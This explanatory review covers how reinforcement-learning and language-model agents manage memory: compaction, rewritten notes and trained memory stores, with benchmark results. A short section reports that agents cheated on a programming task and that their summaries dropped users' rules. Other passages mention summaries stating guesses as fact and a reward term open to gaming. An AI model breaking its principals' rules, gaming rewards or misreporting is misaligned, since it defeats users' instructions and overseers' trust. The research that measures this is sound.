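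In the one-bit note example, a transformer would keep both bits and read the one it needs after seeing the question, so it would never have to guess, but it would need more storage. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a small transformer agent adds 6 KB per step, or about 5 GB after a day at ten decisions per second. The agent also compares each new query with everything it has stored, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this quadratic growth as one reason transformers have had less impact on reinforcement learning than on other fields.

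Linear attention goes back to choosing at writing time. It compresses all past keys and values into one matrix S of fixed size. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) gives a common update, the delta rule:

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

The first term erases part of what the matrix holds under the key k, and the second adds the new value v. If k has length one, a later read with the same key returns (1 − β) × old value + β × new value, which has the same form as the GRU's update. Entries under keys at right angles to k don't change. But a matrix with 128 rows has room for only 128 keys that are all at right angles to each other, and storing more causes interference between entries. Some versions add a forget gate that makes the whole matrix decay.

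Hybrid language models combine many linear layers, which keep a compressed memory of the text, with a few ordinary attention layers, which keep the full record. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that linear layers work well over very short contexts, but that models need attention to recall anything from more than a few hundred tokens (word fragments) back. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) also reports that long-range recall depends disproportionately on some of the attention layers. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the linear layers still contribute to this recall by building the query that the attention layers use, so the compressed memory helps determine what the model retrieves from the full record.

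### Memory failures and credit failures

An agent that fails a memory task may have lost the information, or it may never have learned which earlier action led to the reward. Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, separate these causes with two T-shaped mazes. In the passive maze, as in Allen and colleagues' maze, a cue at the start shows which way to turn at the end. Every delay in the corridor brings an immediate penalty, so the agent can learn each action from its immediate consequences. In the active maze, the agent must first take one step in the opposite direction to see the goal's location, and that step brings a reward only at the end.

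A transformer agent solved the passive maze with a delay of 1,500 steps, while an LSTM agent began to fail at 250. Both failed the active maze at 250. The transformer could remember for that long and it reached the junction, so Ni and colleagues conclude that it had failed to learn the value of the first step. The transformer's memory advantage was much smaller when the agents saw images. In a color-matching game with long delays, it succeeded only slightly more often than the LSTM, and both were close to the one-in-three success rate of guessing.

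Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, use pairs of games that are identical except that one version hides information. They calculate two differences in average score:

- The observability gap is the agent's score in the visible game minus its score in the hidden one. A large gap suggests that its memory isn't recovering the hidden information.
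- The memory bias is the agent's score in the visible game minus the score of an agent with no memory in the same game. If it is negative, the memory makes learning harder even when there is nothing to remember.

Two of their designs scored almost the same in the hidden games, 0.469 and 0.471. The first recovered the hidden information better (its gap was 0.090 smaller), but it was also harder to train (its bias was 0.091 more negative), which cancelled the advantage. In tests on two of the games, a longer hidden vector tended to reduce the gap, and too many memory layers tended to worsen the bias.

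In the visible games, only the current frame matters, but the trained agents' estimates of future reward depended substantially on frames from the first two-thirds of the game. A single noisy frame can therefore stay in a recurrent network's hidden vector and change its actions long afterward.

### Replacing old information

The passive maze tests only whether an agent can keep something. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* joins several mazes end to end, with a new cue in each corridor. These are success rates for corridors of up to ten steps:

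| Memory | One corridor, fixed length | Ten corridors, fixed length | One corridor, random length | Ten corridors, random lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traces that decay at set rates | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Matrix with learned adjustments | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Gated transformer | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

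The LSTM's learned gates seem to explain much of its success, because a recurrent network without gates did well in only a few of the settings tested. The transformer's low scores probably aren't due to poor memory, since it did no better than guessing even with a single short corridor, while Ni and colleagues' transformer handled 1,500 steps. The researchers suspect that rare rewards made training unstable. None of the designs succeeded at the harder versions of a second task, in which the agent had to track several colored cubes that sometimes jumped to new positions.

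*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* tests a design between a recurrent network and a transformer. The agent keeps its last 32 steps or fewer in full. When this buffer fills up, the agent writes a new fixed-size summary from the old summary and the buffer, then clears the buffer. The researchers trained agents on tasks of at most 500 steps and ran them for 4,000. In one task, the agent repeatedly finds a key and then a door in a dark room, and in the other it reaches a series of goals in a maze. The scores are successes per 500 steps late in the run, or after the room or maze has changed:

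| Memory | Storage per agent | Same room | Same maze | New rooms | New mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten summary | 250 KB | 46.0 | 26.6 | 9.4 | 23.0 |
| GRU | 3 KB | 40.6 | 19.1 | 1.6 | 16.1 |
| Growing list of summaries | 3.2 MB | 10.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Full history (transformer) | 24.6 MB | 28.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The GRU came second in every column, using about an eightieth of the winner's storage. *CORA* (2026) cites a similar advantage for Mamba-2, another fixed-size design, which was eight times as memory-efficient as a transformer-based agent. The two growing memories were about as good as the others at 500 steps but collapsed later, when they had to handle much longer records than they had seen in training. Their collapse therefore doesn't mean that keeping more information is harmful in itself. Erasing the growing list of summaries at the start of each attempt prevented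 its decline in the maze, but erasing the transformer's history did not.

Replacing the old summary also worked better than adding to it. A version that added each new summary to the last scored 5.0 instead of 26.6 in the unchanged maze, as its stored numbers drifted and grew to tens of times their normal size. Training each write through the later decisions that used it also helped. Accuracy on a card-counting task was 98.9% with this training, 91.4% without it, and 68.0% when the agent carried no summary.

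To check that the agents used their summaries, the researchers swapped in a summary from a different room. On its next attempt, the agent tended to go first to where the key had been in that other room. However, good scores after 4,000 steps don't show that the agent remembered any one observation for that long, because it sees the key again on every successful attempt. The cue appeared just once in only one of the study's tasks, a T-shaped maze with a 128-cell corridor, which all four designs in the table solved every time.

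## Language-model agents that rewrite their working context

A fixed-size summary can also consist of words. A language model responds only to its working context, the text it can attend to at one step. A long task can produce more text than fits, including web pages, program output and the model's own reasoning, so something has to choose what to keep. Most agent software uses compaction, in which it asks the model to summarize its work so far, deletes the history and continues from the summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reproduces one prompt for this, which includes a warning that the summary will replace the raw history and a request for "the state, next steps, learnings etc."

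The text an agent carries from one step to the next is its memory state, and each rewrite of that text is a write to memory. The same model supplies both the writing rule and the reading rule. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information discarded in a compaction no longer reaches the model in later steps. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, compares the carried text to a belief state, but unlike an exact belief state, the text is not guaranteed to keep everything relevant.

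These memories are far larger than those of typical finite-state controllers, but it is difficult to learn what to write in them. A note of 1,024 tokens, from a vocabulary of about 150,000, can hold up to roughly 17,600 bits.

### MemAgent: overwriting a note

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, had a language model with a window of about 8,000 tokens read documents of up to 3.5 million tokens. It works as follows:

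1. The model receives the question, its current note and the next 5,000 tokens of the document.
2. It writes a new note of up to 1,024 tokens, which replaces the old one.
3. After the last segment, it answers from the question and the note alone.

Each segment takes about the same amount of computation, so the total computation grows in proportion to the document's length. The agent knows the question before it reads anything, which makes writing easier than in the one-bit note example.

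The only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model makes 16 attempts at each training question, and the credit for an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the 16. If 12 attempts are correct, each correct one gets +0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75. Every token in every rewrite the model makes during an attempt gets the same credit, whether or not that rewrite helped. Training relies on these errors in assigning credit averaging out over many attempts, as it did for the cart that learned to set its own memory bits.

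Yu and colleagues trained on documents of up to 60,000 tokens, which take about 12 rewrites. A document of 3.5 million tokens takes about 700. These are the percentages of correct answers on questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles:

| Document length (tokens) | MemAgent, 14 billion parameters | Same-size model with a million-token window | Same-size model given the eight best-matching articles |
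|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 80.5 | 60.2 | 78.1 |
| 112,000 | 81.3 | 50.0 | 76.6 |
| 448,000 | 79.7 | 8.6 | 77.3 |
| 896,000 | 75.8 | 0.0 | 74.2 |
| 3.5 million | 71.1 | Too long | 64.8 |

The note is very stable across rewrites. If each rewrite had even a 1% chance of losing a fact, a fact from the first segment would survive 12 rewrites 89% of the time but 700 rewrites only about one time in 1,000. Training was essential, because the same procedure with an untrained model got much worse as documents grew longer.

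The comparison with full context favors MemAgent, which trained on questions of this kind while the other models did not. That may explain why it was already 20 points ahead at 7,000 tokens, where everything fits in context. On a set of shorter documents packed with relevant information, it barely beat a larger model that had also trained on long documents, 51.0 to 50.7. Simple retrieval was also close behind MemAgent, trailing by two of the test's 128 questions at 896,000 tokens. That gap grew to 11 questions at 1.75 million tokens and was eight at 3.5 million.

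### MEM1: memory and reasoning in one text

A research agent has to decide what to search for next based on what it already knows, rather than receiving documents in a fixed order. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the note with the model's reasoning. On each turn the agent writes an internal state, in which it summarizes what it has learned and works out what to do next. Then it either searches or answers. If it searches, on the next turn it sees the task, this state, the search and the results, and writes a new state. The software then deletes the old state, search and results.

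Each training task contained two questions. The agent earned one point for each exactly correct answer and nothing for keeping the text short. Zhou and colleagues used PPO, which assigns credit to each token using a second network's estimate of the final score, so two rewrites in the same run can receive different amounts of credit.

Deleting text complicates this calculation, because the training program has to compute each token's probability given what the agent could see when it generated that token. Zhou and colleagues join all the turns into one long sequence and use a mask to stop each token from attending to text the agent had already deleted.

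They tested the agent on up to 16 questions at once. The scores are the average number of correct answers:

| Agent | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions | Longest context with 16 questions (tokens) | Time with 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEM1, 7 billion parameters | 0.71 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 1,040 | 8.7 s |
| Untrained 7B model, same rewriting procedure | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 1,330 | 22.1 s |
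| Untrained 7B model, full history | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 4,330 | 15.5 s |
| Untrained 14B model, full history | 0.73 | 1.55 | 0.57 | 3,840 | 29.7 s |

MEM1 answered only 12% of the 16 questions, about 3.5 times as many as the 14B model. Memory may not have been the main obstacle, because the agent had at most 20 turns, with one search per turn, and many of the questions need two searches.

The two untrained 7B agents show that rewriting makes little difference by itself on shorter tasks. What the table can't show is how much of MEM1's advantage comes from its memory and how much from practice at answering several questions. That would take an agent trained on the same two-question tasks with its full history, which Zhou and colleagues did not include. (They did find that learning from reward worked better than imitating rewrites by GPT-4o. On single questions, the two versions answered 41%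 and 30% correctly.)

### Folding as an action

MemAgent and MEM1 rewrite their notes on a fixed schedule. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, instead let the agent decide when to compress by giving it two extra actions. "Branch" starts a subtask, such as checking one candidate answer, and "return" ends it with a short message. The software then removes the subtask's steps from the working context and keeps only the message. The main line of reasoning stays intact, and the agent compresses a subtask only after finishing it.

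The experiment includes the comparison missing from MEM1, because Sun and colleagues trained the full-history and summarizing agents too, starting from the same 36-billion-parameter model. The first two columns of scores are for 150 research questions (BrowseComp-Plus), and the last is for 500 software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified):

| Agent | Working context (tokens) | Research, before training | Research, after training | Software, after training |
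|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 32,000 | 28.6% | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| Full history | 327,000 | 47.8% | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summary whenever the context fills up | 32,000 | 38.6% | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, ordinary reward | 32,000 | 42.0% | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, with added penalties | 32,000 | 42.0% | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Before training, folding did worse than keeping a long history. After training with the added penalties, it did at least as well with a tenth of the working context. It is less certain that folding was better, since it led by 12 research questions out of 150 and three repairs out of 500. The folding agent also made nearly twice as many tool calls on the research questions, so it may have done better there by searching more.

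The three penalties discourage poor folding. The first applies to tokens in the main thread, other than those that start a branch, once that thread fills more than half the window. The second applies when another model judges that a branch has strayed from its subtask, and the third applies to failed tool calls. When training rewarded only the final result, research scores rose, but the main thread nearly doubled in length, to about 22,000 tokens, and the agent finished within its limits less often (74% of the time, down from 81%). With the penalties, the main thread shrank to about 8,000 tokens and the agent finished within its limits 94% of the time.

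*FoldAct* (2025) calculates separate training signals for summary tokens and action tokens so that neither signal dilutes the other.

### Details whose use comes later

An agent that rewrites its context has to predict what will matter later. *KVMem* (2026) explains why this can't always work. If two different histories lead to the same summary, the model can't tell them apart afterward, even if a later question depends on the difference. The one-bit note has the same problem.

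Knowing the question in advance doesn't entirely solve this. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which MemAgent had to name the younger brother of a guest star in a cartoon episode. In segment 143 it read that Brian Doyle-Murray is the older brother of Bill Murray. It mentioned this in its note but dismissed it as not directly relevant, because nothing had yet connected Doyle-Murray to the episode. A later rewrite dropped the fact before MemAgent read, in segment 215, that Doyle-Murray was a guest star.

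In another case, the agent did recognize the crucial fact, the location of a company's headquarters. But its note was already full of other companies' headquarters, and it added the new entry at the end, where the length limit cut it off. These failures are selected examples, though. When Yu and colleagues placed one key fact at the start of the document and another at the end, average accuracy didn't fall.

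*AMBER* (2026) gives similar examples for web-browsing agents. One agent correctly noted that a shop's most recent canceled order was from May, lost this when it later rewrote its notes, and reported an order from April. An agent that could only add to its notes answered correctly.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) measures how much an agent forgets when it compacts its memory. The agent reads a long document containing 12 facts, compacts its memory periodically, and then has to recall all 12. An agent that overwrote its memory with summaries lost about half of the facts, whether it summarized often or rarely. An agent that archived the text and looked up the relevant part for each question recalled about 95%.

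*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measured how compressing an agent's history affects its success on whole tasks. The researchers took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, stopped each one partway through, and had one of 12 models compress the history to a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the compressed version. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best summarizer, Claude Opus 5. Some of the loss may not be due to missing information, because the agent could take no more actions than one of its successful runs had needed, and a second attempt might take longer even with the full history.

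The results differed sharply between web research and programming:

| Share of the task done before compression | Research | Programming | Programming with no history or summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A research agent's findings exist only in its context, so it has more to lose as it goes on. A programming agent's progress is also in the files it has edited, which act as memory, like the gate that the cart leaves open. Early on, adding a summary to the files made little difference. Later, the summary helped by recording what the files don't show, such as which approaches had already failed.

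Chen and colleagues also looked at how runs failed. When a summary left out something critical, the agent repeated finished work more often. Summaries that presented a guess as fact were more common in runs that ended too early than in runs that used up their actions.

### Rules that don't affect the score

An agent can't recover an instruction from files if the instruction appeared only in the conversation. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth nearly all. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

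In 44 real programming sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

This may be because the agent needs the first kind of instruction to continue but can finish the task without the others. If the reward counts only the finished program, a memory that drops the rules can still be optimal. But cheating in these experiments started before the first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain why it began when it did.

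### Longer contexts and better retrieval

An agent with a long enough working context can keep everything and choose what to use once it knows the question. Retrieval offers the same advantage without a long context, because the full text stays in an archive and the agent loads only the relevant parts. On this view, learning to compress is a temporary fix for small context windows.

The strongest evidence against relying on long contexts is getting old. The model with a million-token context that scored zero in the MemAgent comparison dates from early 2025. Also in 2025, Sun and colleagues used a mid-sized model to test a full-history agent with a limit of a million tokens, combining up to 50 questions into one task. Folding's advantage over this agent grew with the number of questions.

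Newer models handle both long contexts and compaction better. Salle and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, and triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted at least 15 times per run on average at the lowest threshold and no more than about twice at the highest, yet scores hardly changed, so the extra context was of little use on these tasks. None of the four alternative compression methods they tried beat an ordinary summary. The experiment used only a few tasks, all with progress saved in files, and never let the context grow close to a million tokens.

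Compression fails almost completely on some inputs. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment that compared a GPT-5 agent using compaction with Recursive Language Models, a method that leaves the input outside the context and lets the model search it with code. The GPT-5 agent scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, where a few passages contain the answer, but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line.

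The case for retrieval is stronger. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that archives the whole history and selects parts of it for each request. On programming sessions, it used about half as much history as an agent that saw everything, and scored 4.1 points higher with one model and 0.8 higher with another. With the first model, the system brought back something it had left out the turn before in 70% of turns, which is impossible with an overwritten summary. On a set of conversations, it beat ordinary summaries by 10 and 31 points. But the full conversations averaged only about 1,000 tokens, so those gains are weak evidence about very long inputs.

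The agent also has to search the right material. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) extends the overwriting approach by letting the agent search its own earlier notes. This could recover the canceled order from May or the fact about Bill Murray, since both were in a note before a later rewrite dropped them. To recover a detail that never made it into a note, the agent would need to search the original text instead.

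None of these 2026 experiments compares a trained rewriting agent with a current model that reads a million tokens directly, so they don't show whether learned compression is still worthwhile at that length. They do weaken the case for overwriting when the agent could keep an archive, since storing text takes little compute compared with having a model attend to it. An agent with an archive still has to choose what to bring into its working context at each step.

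## Language-model agents trained to manage a long-term store

An archive that keeps everything fills up with duplicates, outdated facts and details nobody will ask about. Some agents therefore edit what they keep in a long-term store, a collection of records outside the working context that can last from one conversation or task to the next. The agent can add, change, delete and retrieve these records.

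Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rosetta Memory*, describe the agent's work as a loop with three parts:

1. Read: select or rewrite records from the store Mₜ, given the observation oₜ, to produce a short text m̃ₜ.
2. Act: choose an action aₜ from oₜ and m̃ₜ.
3. Write: record something about oₜ and aₜ to produce the next store, Mₜ₊₁.

The agent acts only on what it has retrieved, so a useful record is worth nothing if the search misses it.

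In the basic loop, a write only adds a record. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) models memory management as a POMDP in which the agent can also update, delete and retrieve records, as in AtomMem. Many systems also let the agent skip a write.

### Prompted and trained stores

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) sorts stores by how much of their management the agent learns through reinforcement learning: none, selected operations, or all of it. In the first group, fixed rules or a prompted language model choose the operations. A prompted model has not learned from the consequences of its writes, even though it may appear to have its own memory policy.

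The idea of learning these choices predates the current systems. In *A Machine with Short-Term, Episodic, and Semantic Memory Systems*, Kim, Cochez and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to decide whether to forget each new memory, store it as an event, or store it as general knowledge. The agent earned rewards by answering questions.

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of prompting failing. A man called Andrew mentioned that he had adopted a dog named Buddy, and later that he had adopted another named Scout. An untrained model treated the second statement as a contradiction, deleted the records about Buddy and added one about Scout. A trained model updated the first record to include both dogs.

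Better instructions can prevent some of these mistakes. The *Memory-R1* prompt tells the model to delete a record if new information contradicts it. The *Memory-R2* (2026) prompt is stricter. It allows deletion only when a new fact proves a record false, not merely outdated, and tells the model to keep earlier facts when updating a record. It also limits each record to one fact and 20 words. But whoever writes the prompt can't know in advance which facts later questions will need.

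### Rewarding a write through a later answer

Memory-R1 uses two language models, a manager that writes to the store and an answering model that reads from it. The manager receives a new fact and the existing records most similar to it. It chooses whether to add a record, update or delete an existing one, or do nothing, and it writes any new text. The answering model then uses the updated store to answer a question. The manager receives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

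There could be a long delay between a write and its reward, but the training data avoid this by combining, in each example, a store built from a few dozen earlier turns of a conversation, one new turn, and the questions linked to that turn. The drawback is that the manager gets little practice at protecting a record through hundreds of later edits.

The more successful version of Memory-R1 uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As in MemAgent's training, the model makes several attempts from the same starting point and earns credit for beating their average. Memory-R1 also divides by the standard deviation, so the credit for write i, called its group-relative advantage, is

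Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the manager samples four writes after hearing about Scout, and the question is how many dogs Andrew has:

| Sampled write | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the Buddy record to include Scout | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Add a separate record about Scout | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Delete Buddy and add Scout | 1 | 0 | −1 |
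| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Training makes the first two writes more likely and the last two less likely, but it doesn't favor the tidier update over the separate record. If the answering model had missed the separate record, only the update would have succeeded. The mean would then be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the update would get +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four writes lead to the same answer, the manager learns nothing from the example.

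Yan and colleagues trained on only 152 questions about long conversations and tested on 1,307. They compared Memory-R1 with Mem0, a store run by prompts, and with a version of their own system that learned by imitating GPT-5. These are the percentages of answers that another language model judged correct:

| System | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
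| Mem0, prompted | 45.7 | 53.3 |
| Imitation of GPT-5 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| Memory-R1 with PPO | 57.5 | 59.5 |
| Memory-R1 with GRPO | 62.7 | 61.5 |

Training helped, but most of the improvement over Mem0 didn't require learning from reward. GRPO scored four points higher than imitation with one model and less than half a point higher with the other, while PPO scored slightly lower than imitation with both.

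The answering model also learned to pick out the relevant records from 60 candidates before answering, so these scores don't isolate the writing rule. Without this filtering step, the Llama system scored 60.1 instead of 62.7. As in the one-bit note, the value of a reading rule depends on the writing rule. Training the answering model added about 5 points with a Llama manager and about 16 with a stronger GPT-4o-mini manager, which built a better store.

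### Training only the writer

*Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by training only the writer. A fixed keyword search retrieves records for each question, and a fixed 32-billion-parameter model answers from them.

The writer is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. It receives a long text in chunks, along with the current store each time. The store has a list of facts, a list of dated events, and a summary of up to 512 tokens that is always in context. After each chunk, the writer can insert, update or delete any number of facts and events, or rewrite the summary.

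The questions come only after the last chunk. The reward for step t is

rₜ = share of questions answered correctly + share of step t's commands that ran + 0.05 × compactness + 0.1 × share of step t's writes judged valid

Compactness is 1 minus the ratio of the store's length to the text's length. Every step in a run gets the same credit for correct answers and compactness, however early it comes. The other two terms differ between steps, so they can penalize a bad write in an otherwise successful run. GRPO then compares eight runs on the same text.

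The training set had 562 texts, including conversations, documents and classification examples. On held-out tasks of the same kinds, the results were:

| Method | Average score | Tokens stored |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 4-billion-parameter writer | 0.389 | 3,900 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as an untrained writer | 0.517 | 4,800 |
| Trained 4-billion-parameter writer | 0.642 | 7,900 |
| Two original chunks retrieved by keyword | 0.567 | 11,300 |
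| No store, text placed directly in context | 0.588 | 10,800 |

The first three rows use the same search and answering model, so they give the clearest evidence that training improves the writing rule. But the trained writer also stored twice as much as the untrained one, so it may partly have learned to store more. On a medical classification task, GPT-4.1-mini stored nearly as much as the trained writer and scored almost the same (0.544 against 0.545). On another classification task, the trained writer scored higher with a similar amount of text (0.658 against 0.519), so the amount stored doesn't fully explain its results.

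### Carrying credit across a cleared context

*Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model, AgeMem, to manage both the store and the working context. Unlike the writer in Memory-R1 and Mem-α, AgeMem also decides what to retrieve. Its input is the context, the store and the task, and it can take six memory actions as well as produce ordinary text. Three add, update and delete records in the store, and the other three retrieve records into the context, summarize part of the context, and filter out irrelevant messages.

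Each training run has three stages:

1. The agent has a conversation that contains useful facts. It can store them, but it doesn't yet know the question.
2. The software clears the context and keeps the store. The agent then receives irrelevant messages, which it can filter or summarize.
3. The agent receives the question, retrieves what it needs and answers.

After the context is cleared, anything the agent learned in the first stage can affect the answer only through the store. The one-bit note has the same structure, since the agent writes it before the question and reads it afterward.

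Each run gets a single reward at the end for its answer and its use of memory. The method uses the GRPO formula to compare eight runs on the same question, then assigns each run's advantage to all its steps. Yu and colleagues call this "step-wise" GRPO, but useful and useless writes in the same run get equal credit, as in MemAgent.

They trained AgeMem only on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and tested it on four other kinds of task as well. These are the scores with Qwen3-4B, out of 100:

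| Task | No store | Untrained AgeMem | Trained AgeMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions (HotpotQA) | 47.5 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 38.5 | 38.0 | 49.0 |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 47.9 | 50.4 | 59.5 |
| Planning problems (PDDL) | 30.1 | 27.5 | 35.1 |
| Following instructions in a grid (BabyAI) | 55.8 | 57.5 | 72.6 |
| Average | 44.0 | 45.6 | 54.3 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 28.1 with no store, 33.4 with the untrained version and 42.0 with the trained one.

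The average gain from training is large with both models, but the pattern in the table is odd. Training raised the score by only one point on the task it used and by 8 to 15 points on the others. One possible explanation is that the model became better at using tools and finishing long tasks in general, not just at managing memory. A model trained on the same questions without a store would help to test this, but the study has none. (With Qwen2.5-7B, training also added nine points on HotpotQA, so memory may have contributed more there.)

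### A controller that leaves the language model alone

In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a small controller around an existing store. In their system, MemCon, the controller decides when and how to use the store, and the language model does the task. They train neither the writer nor the answering model.

The controller's state includes the type of goal, how far the agent has got, whether it is repeating itself, roughly how many records the store has, and whether there is a plan from an earlier success. It chooses from nine actions: retrieving at one of four depths, retrieving with a different query, inserting a saved plan, merging records, deleting records, and doing nothing.

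The controller is a table with an estimated value Q for each pair of state and action. It picks the action with the highest

Q + c × √(ln N ÷ Nₐ)

where N is the number of decisions made in that state, Nₐ is the number of times the controller chose this action there, and c sets how much it explores. With c at 1.4 and 20 decisions so far, an action tried ten times gets a bonus of 0.77 and one tried once gets 2.42. Rewards lie between −0.5 and 1.3, so the controller keeps trying actions it knows little about.

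The reward is 1 plus up to 0.3 for speed if the agent succeeds, and −0.5 if it fails. After each task, the controller moves the value of each choice it made toward the reward, after multiplying the reward by 0.9 for each later memory decision. For example, if the agent succeeds in 15 of its 30 allowed steps, the reward is 1.15. The value of the last decision moves toward 1.15, and the value of one made ten decisions earlier moves toward 0.40.

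Jiang and colleagues built the main version around G-Memory, a store organized as a graph. On 134 household tasks with GPT-4.1-mini, the success rate was 43.3% with no store, 59.7% with G-Memory's fixed retrieval and 64.9% with the learned controller. Adding the store therefore raised the success rate more than learning how to use it did. Saved plans and a rule for splitting up two-object tasks raised the rate further, to 67.9%. With the newer GPT-6 Luna, the full system beat an agent with no store by 12 to 16 points on average across six benchmarks, depending on the agent software.

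The credit rule doesn't reach from one task to the next. If deleting a record helps the agent 50 tasks later, the deletion gets no credit for it. Jiang and colleagues tested a variant that passes some credit back from the next few tasks, using a stream of 400 tasks:

| Tasks | Fixed retrieval | Controller that can't merge or delete | Full controller | With credit across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
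| 1–100 | 44% | 47% | 46% | 46% |
| 101–200 | 48% | 55% | 56% | 56% |
| 201–300 | 47% | 57% | 61% | 62% |
| 301–400 | 45% | 56% | 64% | 65% |

Merging and deleting records became more useful as the store grew, but the extra credit made little difference. The variant passed credit over only about five tasks, so it doesn't show how much a longer delay matters.

### What the reward should pay for

Rewarding only the final answer lets the agent store whatever helps, but the signal is weak when a run contains many writes. Yu and colleagues compared this answer-only reward with their full reward, which also rewards good management of the store and the context. On HotpotQA, the full reward raised the answer score from 0.509 to 0.544 with one model and from 0.546 to 0.555 with the other. With the second model, a judge's rating of the stored records rose much more, from 0.415 to 0.605, so a large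 gain in the store's rated quality may improve answers only slightly.

Extra rewards can also encourage the wrong behavior. AgeMem gives part of its reward to any run that updates or deletes at least one record, whether or not the record needed changing. This part makes up a third of the memory reward, which has the same weight as the reward for the answer, so one pointless deletion adds a third as much reward as a correct answer. Trained agents did little to exploit this, averaging 0.2 to 0.6 updates and deletions per run.

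In Mem-α, the check on each write's content was important. Without it, the average score fell from 0.642 to 0.543. Rewarding compactness was more delicate:

| Weight on compactness | Average score | Tokens stored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.630 | 7,900 |
| 0.05 | 0.642 | 7,900 |
| 0.2 | 0.525 | 4,700 |
| 0.4 | 0.509 | 3,600 |

If the writer shortens the store for a 10,000-token text from 8,000 tokens to 4,000, compactness rises from 0.2 to 0.6. With a weight of 0.05, that increase counts for 0.02, as much as two more correct answers in 100. With a weight of 0.4, it counts for 0.16, so the writer still gains if the shorter store loses 15 answers in 100. Scores fell most on tasks that depend on many stored examples. With a weight of 0.2, the score on one classification task fell from 0.658 to 0.176, while the score on a reading-comprehension task rose slightly.

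The way answers are scored during training also affects the results. When Yan and colleagues trained the answering model using a language model's judgment of its answers instead of exact matches, the share of answers judged correct rose from 57.5% to 63.6%. But the answers became longer and overlapped less with the reference answers. For example, when asked whether two people had studied together, the model added an explanation to its "yes".

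### Transfer to other tasks, stores and models

Learned policies often transfer to new tasks. Memory-R1 trained a system on one set of conversations and tested it on questions from another, LongMemEval, without further training. Training with GRPO raised the system's judged accuracy from 44.2% to 55.4% with Llama and from 53.2% to 57.8% with Qwen, but training with PPO lowered it to 47.4% with Qwen.

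Mem-α also worked on texts much longer than those it was trained on, which had at most 30,000 tokens. On a benchmark with texts of up to 474,000 tokens, it averaged 0.592, compared with 0.502 for plain retrieval. MemAgent and MEM1, which keep a single short note, scored 0.198 and 0.071. Both were designed to have the question available while reading, so this test was harder for them than those in their own studies.

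Training MemCon's controller on one type of task mainly helped it learn another type faster. A controller trained on household tasks and then frozen scored 35% on science experiments, barely above the 34% for fixed retrieval. When it could keep learning, it reached 39% and settled on a policy after 17 tasks, while a controller trained from scratch reached 38% and took 34 tasks.

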